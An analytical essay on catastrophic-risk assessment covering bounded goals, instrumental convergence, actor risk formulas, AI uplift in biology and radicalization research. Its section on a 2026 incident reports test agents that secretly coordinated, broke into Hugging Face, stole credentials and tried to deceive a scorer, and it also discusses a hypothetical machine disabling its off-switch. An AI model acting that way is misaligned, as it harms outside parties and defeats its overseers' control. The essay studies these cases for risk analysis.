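Suppose a factory asks one machine to make 100 paperclips and another to make as many as possible. If the first machine succeeds, the world contains 100 more paperclips and is otherwise much the same, so its goal is order 2+ at most. The second machine fully achieves its goal only when it has turned every available atom into paperclips, so that goal is order 0.

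This difference depends on how much each machine gains from further effort. The second machine values its millionth paperclip as much as its first. The first machine gains nothing from a 101st, so it seems to have no reason to continue.

But it can't be certain that it has succeeded. A paperclip might be faulty, or the count might be wrong. Suppose that the machine wants to maximise the probability that 100 good paperclips exist, that this probability is 99 per cent when production ends, and that each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. After n checks the probability is

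P(success) = 1 − 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes a machine that has to make exactly one million paperclips. One check might raise the machine's confidence that it has succeeded to 99.9 per cent, and a second to 99.99, but no number of checks raises it to 100. If checking has no downside for the machine, it always has a reason to check again, and then to build better instruments for checking.

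Even a small penalty for each check changes the result. If the penalty is equivalent to a 0.1-point drop in the machine's chance of success, the machine makes the first check, which raises that chance by 0.9 points, and then stops, because a second check would raise it by only 0.09. A similar penalty wouldn't stop the open-ended machine as long as each new batch was worth more than the penalty.

The first machine can have a stronger reason to resist being switched off than to keep checking. If there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes, disabling the switch raises its chance of success by about 2 percentage points. That reason mostly disappears once the job is done, but much can go wrong before then.

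A designer could instead ask the machine to be 95 per cent sure of having 100 paperclips. The machine would then not need to check, but it would also have no reason to prefer stopping over seizing a steelworks, since both plans meet the target. To be safe, the goal must also account for side effects, or at least for what people have permitted. An entry for a bounded goal should therefore record how much certainty the goal requires and whether it penalises harm to others.

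### How much instrumental convergence predicts

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests the convergence thesis by asking what a rational agent would do if its desires were chosen at random. He finds that such an agent would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open for later. He doesn't find a general tendency towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the argument supports a prediction of catastrophe only weakly.

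The tendency to keep choices open can be strong in one decision and weak in another. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome, while staying on lets a machine choose later among nine others. If the machine ranks the ten outcomes at random, there is a 90 per cent chance that its top-ranked outcome requires staying on. Now suppose that cooperating with people leaves nine outcomes open and seizing power leaves eleven different ones. The chance that its top-ranked outcome requires seizing power is only 55 per cent. An attempt to seize power is also usually risky, so a tendency to leave less to chance could count against it. These percentages also depend on how finely one divides the outcomes, and counting the steps to a catastrophe involves the same difficulty.

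In *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* (2024), David Thorstad criticises several mathematical arguments for power-seeking and distinguishes wanting some power from wanting enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money helps with most human goals, but few people rob banks. Evidence that an AI system wants more computing power is therefore not evidence that it would overthrow anyone to get it.

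One reply is that people refrain from robbing banks mainly because they would probably be caught and they think it wrong. A machine far more capable than its overseers might lack both reasons. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the convergence thesis but thinks it may predict little about most agents, and more about those with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the objections are reassuring about present systems but much less so about a superintelligence.

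Another reply is that real goals aren't random. Training could make machines considerate, and therefore safer than Gallow's model implies. But developers also reward systems for finishing long, difficult tasks, which persistence and extra access often help with, and this could make machines more dangerous.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI had been testing how well its systems could break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specified weakness in a specified program and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The instructions ruled out any other method, and the agents were supposed to work in isolation.

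Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken in the required way, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, roughly 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack.

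The 700 agents that took part in the attack were a small minority of all the agents, but most of those that had found the others joined. Of 533 agents that had been using the main message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent took part.

Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task, but they had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could deceive it, rather than to find answers. An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials more generally. An agent could have several motives,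 and METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The scorer OpenAI used didn't check the agents' method, so they could have submitted their flags and received full marks. They resembled the machine with 100 paperclips, which may already have succeeded but goes to great lengths to make sure.

METR found that many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, though this rarely stopped them. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." These findings contradict an earlier report, published in July by Fortune (2026), that the AI hadn't known it was hacking.

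### Narrow goals and unauthorised harm

Passing a software test would have harmed nobody, so the agents' assigned goal was order 2+ at most. The harm came from their methods, and largely from tasks they couldn't complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

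The incident gives some support to instrumental convergence. OpenAI found that some agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, information and credentials that might be useful to the group. The evidence fits self-preservation less well, because some agents risked ending their own runs, or ended them deliberately, so that others could learn something about the scorer. Several of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they thought they had little to lose.

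Habits from training may explain much of this behaviour without any reasoning from a final goal. OpenAI found that training had rewarded complex forms of cheating, and that these became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. It also believes the secret communication grew out of training that allowed agents to work together. In a later test, the tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the agents ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses for its public products. A fixed desire for power would probably not depend so heavily on the agents' instructions and software.

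The agents broke in deliberately, but they did it to get a better score, and none of this is evidence that they wanted a catastrophe. No motive on METR's list involves hurting people, and the agents mostly deceived the scorer and automated security checks, only rarely humans. Some agents refused to take part. Another stole credentials but refrained from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and when one agent proposed emailing a researcher for access to data, another vetoed it.

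METR didn't investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It relied heavily on AI systems to read the records, and its account of motives depends on the agents' written reasoning reflecting what drove them.

The lack of ill will is also only partly reassuring. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal impression that the incident was more than halfway from the simple cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The agents in this incident often got in each other's way and, as far as METR could tell, never found a general way to fool the scorer. But even agents that don't hate people could fit Cotra's scenario if they pursued some unauthorised goal for longer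 and hid it from humans as carefully as these agents tried to hide their cheating from a scorer.

OpenAI now plans to reward its models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with a bounded goal could then finish by reporting that the task is impossible, which gives it less reason to break into another company's computers. The reward is hard to set correctly because it must be large enough that the agent stops looking for ways to cheat, but small enough that it doesn't give up on hard tasks it could solve.

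## From a goal to a probability: willingness and resources

A man who wants humanity to die out poses almost no danger if he has no money or followers and has never acted on that wish. A government that only wants to keep a border province may pose far more, because it has an army and has used it before. If we judged the two by their goals alone, the man would look much more dangerous.

### Three factors

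The researchers who devised the orders proposed ranking actors by goal, willingness and resources. The goal is judged by how much closer to catastrophe the world would be if the actor achieved it. Willingness is how ready the actor is to act on the goal, especially by extreme means such as harming people or destabilising society. Resources are the money, skill, organisation, technology and authority the actor can use to pursue it.

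Each factor needs different evidence. An analyst can assess a goal by estimating how much achieving it would change the probability of catastrophe. The best guide to willingness is usually what an actor has already done and what it has given up for its cause. If a group has no record, the analyst can look at how often similar groups have acted, though it may be hard to decide which groups are similar. Resources, such as an army's budget or a laboratory's staff, are the easiest to count, but the totals don't show how likely a group is to succeed, since even a rich group can fail because it lacks one specialist.

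The researchers think resources can change the fastest. A billionaire or a state might start funding a small group, or the group might infiltrate an AI company and gain a powerful system overnight. More efficient software also lowers the resources an actor needs. This seems right for small groups, but a state with a large arsenal already has the means, and its willingness to use them can change within hours if a neighbour attacks.

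### A formula for the added risk

The researchers didn't say how to combine the three factors. The formula below doesn't come from their work or any other published source, and is only a simple way to put the factors together:

added risk = P(tries) × [P(succeeds) × h + P(fails) × f]

P(tries) is the probability that the actor makes a serious attempt within some period, such as ten years. P(succeeds) and P(fails) are the probabilities that an attempt, once made, succeeds or fails, so they add up to 1. The actor adds h to the probability of existential catastrophe if it achieves its goal, and f if it tries and fails. The goal mostly determines h, willingness mostly determines P(tries), resources mostly determine P(succeeds), and the actor's methods strongly affect f.

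Suppose a sect wants human extinction. It has a 50% chance of making an attempt, but an attempt has only a one in 10 million chance of succeeding. Success is itself the catastrophe, so h is 1. A failed attempt has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe another way, such as by provoking a war.

0.5 × [0.0000001 × 1 + 0.9999999 × 0.000001] ≈ 0.00000055

Suppose a state wants to win a war. It has a 10 per cent chance of starting one and, if it does, an even chance of winning. Winning would add 0.1 per cent to the probability of existential catastrophe, and losing would add 0.5 per cent because a government facing defeat may do something desperate.

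0.1 × [0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 0.005] = 0.0003

All these numbers are invented. Under them, the state adds over 500 times as much risk as the sect, even though the sect's goal is order 0, the state's is order 2+, and the sect is five times as likely to act. In the last row of the table, the sect has a much better chance of success.

| Actor | P(tries) | P(succeeds) | h | f | Added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
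| Sect that wants extinction | 0.5 | 0.0000001 | 1 | 0.000001 | About 0.00000055 |
| State that wants to win a war | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0003 |
| The same sect, far more capable | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.000001 | About 0.0005 |

The more capable sect now poses a greater risk than the state. The two risks are equal when the sect's chance of success is about 0.0006, 6,000 times its original chance. The danger from an omnicidal group therefore depends mainly on its capability, and Kallenborn and Ackerman found that such a group would need far more capability than a typical terrorist organisation has.

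A company that wants to lead the AI market needs no unusual willingness. It is already trying, so P(tries) is 1 and would not reduce the contribution of h and f, even if their values are small.

### Many weak actors and a few strong ones

The comparison above is between one sect and one state, but there could be many sects. About 545 sects like that one would add as much risk as the state. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) studies this kind of trade-off for biological risks, comparing biohackers, disgruntled postdocs and bad governments.

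Their model is a chain of N steps from an actor's intent to a biological event, and the actor has to pass every step. They assume that actors' power follows a power law, so weak actors are far more numerous than strong ones. They also assume that the chance of passing a step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. It is close to zero for the weakest actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near certainty for the strongest.

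If the steps are independent and equally hard, the expected number of successes among actors with power x is

n(x) × s(x)^N

where n(x) is the number of such actors and s(x) is their chance of passing one step. Weak actors have a large n and a small s. Raising s to a high power shrinks it quickly, so a long chain favours the strong.

Suppose 1,000 weak actors each have a 20 per cent chance of passing any step, 10 strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and all of them try. These numbers are also invented.

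| Steps | Expected successes by weak actors | Expected successes by strong actors | Weak actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 8.1 | 83% |
| 4 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 20% |
| 6 | 0.06 | 5.3 | 1% |

*Who Should We Fear More* finds the same pattern in its general result. If a biological event occurred, a powerful actor would probably be behind it, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But if causing such an event requires fewer steps, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

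If the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one limits actors the most. For example, if an actor has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of three steps and a 1 per cent chance of passing a fourth, its overall chance of success is about 0.7 per cent. Making the three easy steps certain would raise this only to 1 per cent, whereas raising the chance of passing the hard step from 1 to 10 per cent would raise it to about 7 per cent.

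The main result is about who would probably be responsible if a biological event happened, not how likely the event is, and most such events would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Differences in willingness could also reverse the ranking of strong and weak actors. If only one strong actor in 1,000 would ever try, while every weak actor would, weak actors would account for about 92 per cent of the successes in the six-step example.

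The steps may not be independent. Someone who passes a difficult step has shown unusual skill or persistence and may be more likely to pass the next one. A long chain would then stop fewer weak actors than multiplying the probabilities of the steps suggests.

The EA Forum post *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* describes large numbers of motivated small actors as the likely source of most of the risk if the technology spreads, and the risk from state programmes as mostly one of accidental or unauthorised release. It presents this as a worldview rather than a case meant to persuade sceptics. This view is compatible with Sandberg and Nelson's model, in which weak actors overtake strong ones once enough of the steps have been removed. The point about accidental release also exposes a gap in the formula, because a state whose weapon escapes from a laboratory may never have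 meant to use it. To include such accidents, "tries" has to cover building the weapon as well as using it, and f has to include the chance that it escapes.

### Evidence on AI assistance

AI could make weak actors more dangerous by making some of the steps easier. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much AI improves what people can do.

The best evidence on practical work is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models from mid-2025. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together model the production of a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

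That difference isn't statistically significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling. People with AI also tended to get further before they got stuck.

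Some conditions made the task easier than it would be for a real attacker. Every participant had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain, and the AI models ran without their usual safety filters. Other conditions made it harder, since a real group could take longer than eight weeks and ask an expert for help.

The benefit is much larger for tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biology problems (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts working without it on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern instead of being assigned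 at random. AI models alone often did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that people could get more out of the same models with practice.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain only through practice. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026) found another explanation when they re-examined the trial's transcripts and notebooks for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. The original analysis counted 56 participants in the AI group as having made the right choice at a planning step that required no manual skill. Only 29 of them then used an approach that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. The success rate at the hands-on stage may therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent implied by the original count.

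Rodriguez and colleagues blame part of the failure on wrong advice from the models, and report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. The trial therefore probably understates how much newer models can help a novice. It is unclear by how much, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better with their hands, and a novice who gets correct advice may still fail to carry it out.

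Institutions that assess these risks are cautious about what any single test can establish. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, describes getting information from a model as "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still face technical, operational and motivational barriers, and she says it is very hard to test the risk from end to end. Her team also found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were about as capable as leading models, and that removing their safeguards was cheap. A company that refuses dangerous requests therefore protects people only as long as attackers lack a good alternative. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews how far such evaluations are from estimating real-world risk.

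Some researchers have nevertheless tried to estimate the overall effect. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses a model in which AI assistance could raise the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. That nearly sevenfold increase depends on the model's assumptions about how much AI helps, and an epidemic is far less severe than extinction.

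### Whether AI changes the ranking

For a single sect with the original numbers, a 1.4-fold increase in the chance of success would raise the sect's added risk only from 0.00000055 to 0.00000057. A sevenfold increase would raise it to 0.00000085, and the state would still add about 350 times as much.

Small gains at many steps could change this, because they multiply. In the six-step example, doubling the weak actors' chance at one step raises their share of successes from about 1 per cent to 2 per cent. Doubling it at all six raises their share to 44 per cent. So whether AI changes the ranking depends on how many steps it helps with and whether they include the hardest one.

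The trial gives little sign of such compounding. If AI made each of three core tasks 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and the gains multiplied, completing all three would become about 2.7 times as likely. Hong and colleagues estimated 1.3 times for the core sequence, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This is somewhat reassuring about the models of mid-2025, but less so about newer ones if their advice has improved as much as Rodriguez and colleagues report.

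AI could also affect how many people try. *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, which models cyberattacks, separates the number of attackers from the number of attempts each one makes. AI might increase either. The sects would add roughly 100 times as much risk if they made 100 times as many attempts, even if each attempt were no more likely to succeed. Guerra raises the possibility that a model might motivate someone to cause harm. A laboratory trial can't measure that effect, since the researchers choose the task and the participants have no harmful purpose of their own.

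Powerful actors will also use AI. In the example of the state, defeat is more dangerous than victory, so AI could increase or reduce the risk, depending on whether it makes defeat more or less likely.

### Linked factors, guesses and rare events

Suppose AI raises the state's chance of victory from 50 to 90 per cent. If nothing else changes, its added risk falls from 0.0003 to 0.00014, because a desperate defeat becomes much less likely. But a government that expects to win has more reason to start a war. If its chance of starting one rises from 10 to 30 per cent, the added risk becomes 0.00042, which is higher than the original 0.0003. Because the three factors aren't independent, an analyst who changes one while holding the others fixed can get even the direction of the effect wrong.

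Multiplying averages across many groups causes a similar problem. If 10 groups in 100 are willing to attack and 10 in 100 are able to, multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of one group that is both. The real number could be from zero to 10. It might be low if groups disciplined enough to build up resources rarely wish to destroy everything, or high if willing groups work hard to become able.

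The numbers are also guesses, but the ranking can hold even if they are far off. Suppose that the state's f could be ten times higher or lower than 0.005, and the sect's chance of success a thousand times higher or lower than one in 10 million. The state's lowest added risk is then 0.000075, still above the sect's highest, which is about 0.00005. An analyst can therefore have some confidence in the ranking without believing any of the individual figures. If the ranges overlap, the analyst can't tell which actor is more dangerous.

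Using historical data doesn't remove the guesswork. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* includes a calculation, which it calls "naive", based on past deaths from biological and chemical terrorism. Attacks that kill ten times as many people are about a third as likely. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills more than 5 billion people gives a probability of

(5 billion)^−0.5 ≈ 0.000014

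With one attack a year, and a 10 per cent chance that so many deaths would eventually lead to extinction, the yearly risk is about 1.4 in a million. Changing the exponent from −0.5 to −0.6 would cut the result to about a ninth, and changing it to −0.4 would make it about nine times as large. The calculation also assumes that the pattern continues for attacks vastly larger than any so far, though such attacks might require quite different abilities.

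Estimates like these improve very slowly with experience. If one forecaster puts the yearly risk of existential catastrophe at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, 80 years without a catastrophe would be only about 8 per cent more likely under the second estimate than under the first.

More common events provide better feedback. Researchers can check how often groups with violent beliefs attempt an attack, how often the police stop them, and how often novices using AI complete a laboratory task. Within a few years, these checks could correct estimates of P(tries) and of the earlier steps towards success. They would improve estimates of h and f much less, because h and f depend on what happens after a war or an attack on a scale nobody has yet seen.

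## Judging danger from stated goals

Analysts judging whether an actor will try to cause harm usually start with what the actor says, in a manifesto, a sermon, a party programme or a company charter. Such statements can overstate or understate the danger. Millions of people say alarming things and never hurt anyone, while at least one government ran a vast weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned it.

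### How many speakers would act

Suppose that 1 person in 100,000 would commit mass murder out of a wish to destroy society. Eighty per cent of these people say so beforehand, and 1 per cent of everyone else says the same thing out of anger, as a joke or to shock. The numbers are invented, but they show what happens when a rare danger meets a common way of talking. In a population of 10 million:

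| | Say it | Don't say it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would act | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Wouldn't act | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

About 100,000 people say it and 80 of them would act, which is roughly 1 speaker in 1,250. A fifth of the people who would act stay silent. The general rule is

P(acts | says it) = P(says it | acts) × P(acts) / P(says it)

The statement is still some evidence, because a person who makes it is about 80 times more likely to act than the average member of the population. But that person is unlikely to act, because the probability for an average person is very small.

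A second sign of danger can help far more than a more forceful statement of the same goal. Suppose half of the 80 dangerous speakers also make preparations that the police could notice, and only 1 in 10,000 of the harmless speakers does anything similar. That leaves 40 dangerous people and about 10 harmless ones, so four in five of those who both talk and prepare would act. The police would still miss 60 of the original 100 dangerous people.

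Rates for the general public don't apply to people with power. If 1 ruler in 100 would start a war of conquest, and the percentages for talk stayed the same, about 45 per cent of the rulers who announced such a war would start one. So it is reasonable to take a threat from a head of state much more seriously than the same words from a stranger online, even without considering the ruler's army.

### Radical opinion and radical action

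Nobody knows how often people who want to destroy humanity act on that goal, but researchers have studied the gap between opinion and action in terrorism. McCauley and Moskalenko (2017) describe it with two pyramids in *Understanding Political Radicalization*. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, through those who sympathise with it and those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel a personal duty to use violence. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, through legal activists and lawbreakers, to terrorists who attack civilians. People can skip levels in either pyramid, and someone high in one isn't necessarily high in the other.

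McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that 99 per cent of people with radical ideas never act on them. Many writers repeat this figure, but it comes from comparing polls with rough counts of offenders, not from following believers over time. In polls, at least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain said that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. That is about 50,000 adults in each country, compared with perhaps hundreds of people who took part in jihadist violence. Five hundred would be 1 per cent of those who justified it. The share of people with radical ideas who act could be lower still, because according to McCauley and Moskalenko, many people join in violence without holding such ideas. They do so for revenge, for status, to escape their problems or because they love someone already involved.

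The gap between thought and action also exists outside politics. In one survey, about 45 per cent of American college students reported suicidal thoughts, while 5 per cent had ever attempted suicide. In another, as many as 91 per cent reported thoughts of killing someone. In *QAnon*, the psychologists Moskalenko and McCauley (2021) apply the same reasoning to the QAnon conspiracy theory, an American movement whose bizarre beliefs millions of people share. Some followers took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but Moskalenko and McCauley judge the threat of radical action from the movement to be relatively small.

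Other researchers agree that sympathy for violence differs from involvement in it, but disagree about what leads people from one to the other. Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen (2022), in *The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) Model of Violent Extremism*, argue that many existing models mix up the two. Their model plots them on separate axes. In it, political grievances such as repression and discrimination push people towards sympathy, while personal incentives such as pay, protection, belonging and status push them towards involvement. Grievances affect involvement only indirectly, by making people more open to the incentives.

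If that is right, a manifesto full of grievances is weak evidence of whether its author will attack. McCauley (2020), in *The ABC Model*, doubts that the account fits lone attackers. He gives the example of Clayton Waagner, who left his wife and children and twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States with letters containing fake anthrax. Waagner seems to have gained nothing personally and to have acted for the reason he gave. McCauley and Moskalenko think such people are rare. Such people still matter here, because someone who wants everyone dead is unlikely to find many others willing to help.

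Opportunity can also lead people to act on views they had only stated. Humam al-Balawi, a Jordanian doctor, praised suicide bombing on the internet for months without acting. Then Jordanian intelligence officers sent him to Pakistan to contact al-Qaeda's leadership. The militants he met there offered him a bomb vest, and he used it to kill several CIA officers at a base in Afghanistan. He wrote that he would have been ashamed to refuse. His opinions had barely changed, so an analyst who tracked only those would have missed what made him dangerous.

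The broadest attempt to measure these links is *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 127 studies from democratic countries. It reports correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

| Relationship | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Radical attitudes and radical intentions | 0.48 | 0.38 to 0.56 |
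| Radical attitudes and radical behaviour | 0.30 | 0.19 to 0.41 |
| Criminal record and radical behaviour | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.56 |
| Previous imprisonment and radical behaviour | 0.63 | 0.57 to 0.67 |

Attitudes predict people's stated intentions better than their behaviour. Judging by the squared correlations, attitudes share 23 per cent of their variation with intentions but only 9 per cent with behaviour. A criminal record predicts radical behaviour about as well as radical attitudes do. Imprisonment looks like a much stronger predictor, but that estimate rests on only two samples. The results for attitudes and behaviour varied enormously between studies, and none of these correlations shows causation.

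A correlation of 0.30 can be consistent with the claim that 99 per cent of radicals never act. Several of the studies compared known terrorists with other people, so their samples contained far more terrorists than any real population does. These studies can show that terrorists hold radical attitudes more often than others, but not what proportion of people with those attitudes become terrorists.

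In the newest large study, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions*, Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,407 people in 40 countries to find which of the 12 strongest correlates from the meta-analysis still matter when tested against one another. Three were consistently linked to willingness to use violence: a readiness to explain away the wrongness of violence, an obsessive attachment to a cause, and a feeling that one's group suffers discrimination. General support for radical violence, also among the 12, was not. The first two links also appeared among 80 jihadists in Spanish prisons, while the evidence for perceived discrimination was weaker there. Even among the prisoners, the study measured willingness to use violence rather than violence itself, so it improves on a simple opinion poll but does not show who will go on to act, as al-Balawi did.

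These findings come from studies of political and religious violence, where attackers usually want their own side to live. Nobody has a comparable sample of people who tried to end humanity. The research gives good grounds to expect that most people who say they want to end humanity won't act on it, but it doesn't provide a reliable percentage of those who will.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Almost everyone who writes about omnicidal terrorism mentions Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, had taught for years that a nuclear war was coming. At first he said that enough spiritual training by enough followers might prevent it. In February 1990 he and 24 other members stood for parliament and all lost badly, and his prophecies became darker. He also taught that killing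 someone could benefit the victim by sending the soul to a better rebirth. Given this history, people understandably list Aum among groups that wanted everyone dead.

The sociologist Mark Juergensmeyer interviewed Aum members after the attack, some of them in prison, and concluded instead that the group never aimed to destroy humanity. Members expected outside powers to cause the prophesied nuclear war, and they believed that Aum would help them survive it. Afterwards they would rebuild the world and hold power in Japan. In his view, the prophecy gave their lives meaning and explained why they needed a strong organisation.

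Kallenborn and Ackerman take the opposite view in their article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. They write that Aum sought to start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union, and that Asahara expected to emerge from it as a new Christ. In their view, this belief is why Aum pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons at all.

Juergensmeyer's interviews are valuable because he asked the believers directly, but members facing trial or public disgust had strong reasons to play down what they had wanted. Many ordinary members also knew nothing about the weapons. Asahara could have settled the question, but he never gave a coherent account before Japan executed him in 2018. The contrary view doesn't fit the dates, because the Soviet Union broke up in 1991 and a war between the superpowers can't have been the purpose of an attack in 1995.

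Aum's targets fit an organisation protecting itself from the authorities better than one trying to bring about the end of the world. In 1994 it released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. It attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, when the police were about to raid its premises, and Japanese courts concluded that Asahara wanted to disrupt the investigation. Aum may still have had a larger plan for later, since it was spending far more on weapons than it needed to intimidate judges.

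Juergensmeyer, Kallenborn and Ackerman all describe people who expected to survive, so Aum's goal was probably not order 0. If Aum meant to start a nuclear war, its goal was order 1. If it meant only to be ready to rule after a war that others started, its goal was order 2+, although its methods killed people in either case.

Aum's case also shows that alarming words shouldn't be dismissed altogether. Its prophecies were public, and its members were dangerous. But thousands of religious groups predict the end of the world, and Aum's actions set it apart. It recruited chemists, built a large chemical plant and, by late 1994, had left traces of nerve agent in the soil near its compound. A national newspaper reported those traces on 1 January 1995, eleven weeks before the subway attack.

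### The label "apocalyptic"

Aum helped make "apocalyptic terrorism" a standard term. Meggitt, a scholar of religion, wants scholars to stop using it. In *The study of terrorism and the problem of “apocalyptic”*, he finds that terrorism researchers use the word "apocalyptic" in at least three ways. Some mean only that an attack is catastrophic. Others mean that the attackers also hope to bring about a new world. Still others mean that the attackers' ideas derive from ancient texts such as the Book of Revelation. Two analysts can therefore both call a group apocalyptic but believe quite different things about it.

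He also objects to the assumption that such a belief controls everything its holder does. People can hold it half-heartedly or only from time to time. Groups may even be most violent when the belief is fading and members are starting to leave. The belief also doesn't have to be destructive. It has been central to the Jehovah's Witnesses for generations, and one of Meggitt's students told a class that he expected the world to end in his lifetime, just as his father and grandfather had expected in theirs.

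Meggitt's best example of a careless reading concerns Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011. A scholar gave great weight to a line from Revelation in Breivik's manifesto, about a pale horse whose rider is Death. That line is the only quotation from Revelation in the manifesto's 1,518 pages, and Breivik quotes Tennyson just as often. Meggitt calls the habit of seeing existential threats too readily "pale horse syndrome".

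Meggitt is right that the word does more harm than good as a summary of a group's intentions. He is less convincing when he argues from past death tolls that terrorists pose no existential threat. Few attacks in recent decades have killed more than 100 people, which suggests that past groups had limited capability but is weak evidence of what a future group might want or be able to do. An agency also still has to decide which believers to worry about, and his criticism doesn't solve that problem. It would do better to drop the adjective and ask whether members think they must start the destruction themselves, whom they expect to survive, and how those beliefs have changed over the past few years.

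### Whether Iran's leaders could be deterred

A similar argument about a whole government took place while Mahmoud Ahmadinejad was president of Iran, from 2005 to 2013. He often spoke publicly about the return of the Mahdi, the messianic figure of Islam. In August 2006 the historian Bernard Lewis argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that for leaders who welcomed the end of the world, mutual assured destruction "is not a constraint; it is an inducement". He noted that 22 August that year coincided with a significant date in the Islamic calendar. He thought it wise to bear in mind the possibility of an attack then, though he called it far from certain, and no attack took place that day.

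The political scientist Kenneth Waltz took the opposite view in *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb* (2012). He argued that Iran's rulers wanted to survive, like other rulers, and that nuclear weapons would make them more cautious. Their record gave him some support. In 1988 Ayatollah Khomeini accepted a ceasefire in the war with Iraq, a decision he compared to drinking poison. He could have fought on if he had wanted martyrdom for his whole country, but he stopped because the war was going badly and threatened the Islamic Republic.

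The same war also counts against Waltz. Iran had driven Iraqi forces from most of its territory by 1982 but kept fighting for six more years, with enormous losses. The record therefore fits a government that would sacrifice a great many of its people but not its own existence. Deterrence requires only that leaders care about their state's survival, not that they be moderate or value individual lives highly.

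Another weakness in Lewis's argument is that he drew conclusions about nuclear war from a president's speeches, but in Iran the Supreme Leader commands the armed forces. An alarming statement is much stronger evidence when it comes from the person who would give the order. Waltz relied on leaders' behaviour, which is better evidence than speeches, but those leaders had no nuclear weapons, so their behaviour can't show for certain what they would do if they had them.

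### When reassuring words mislead

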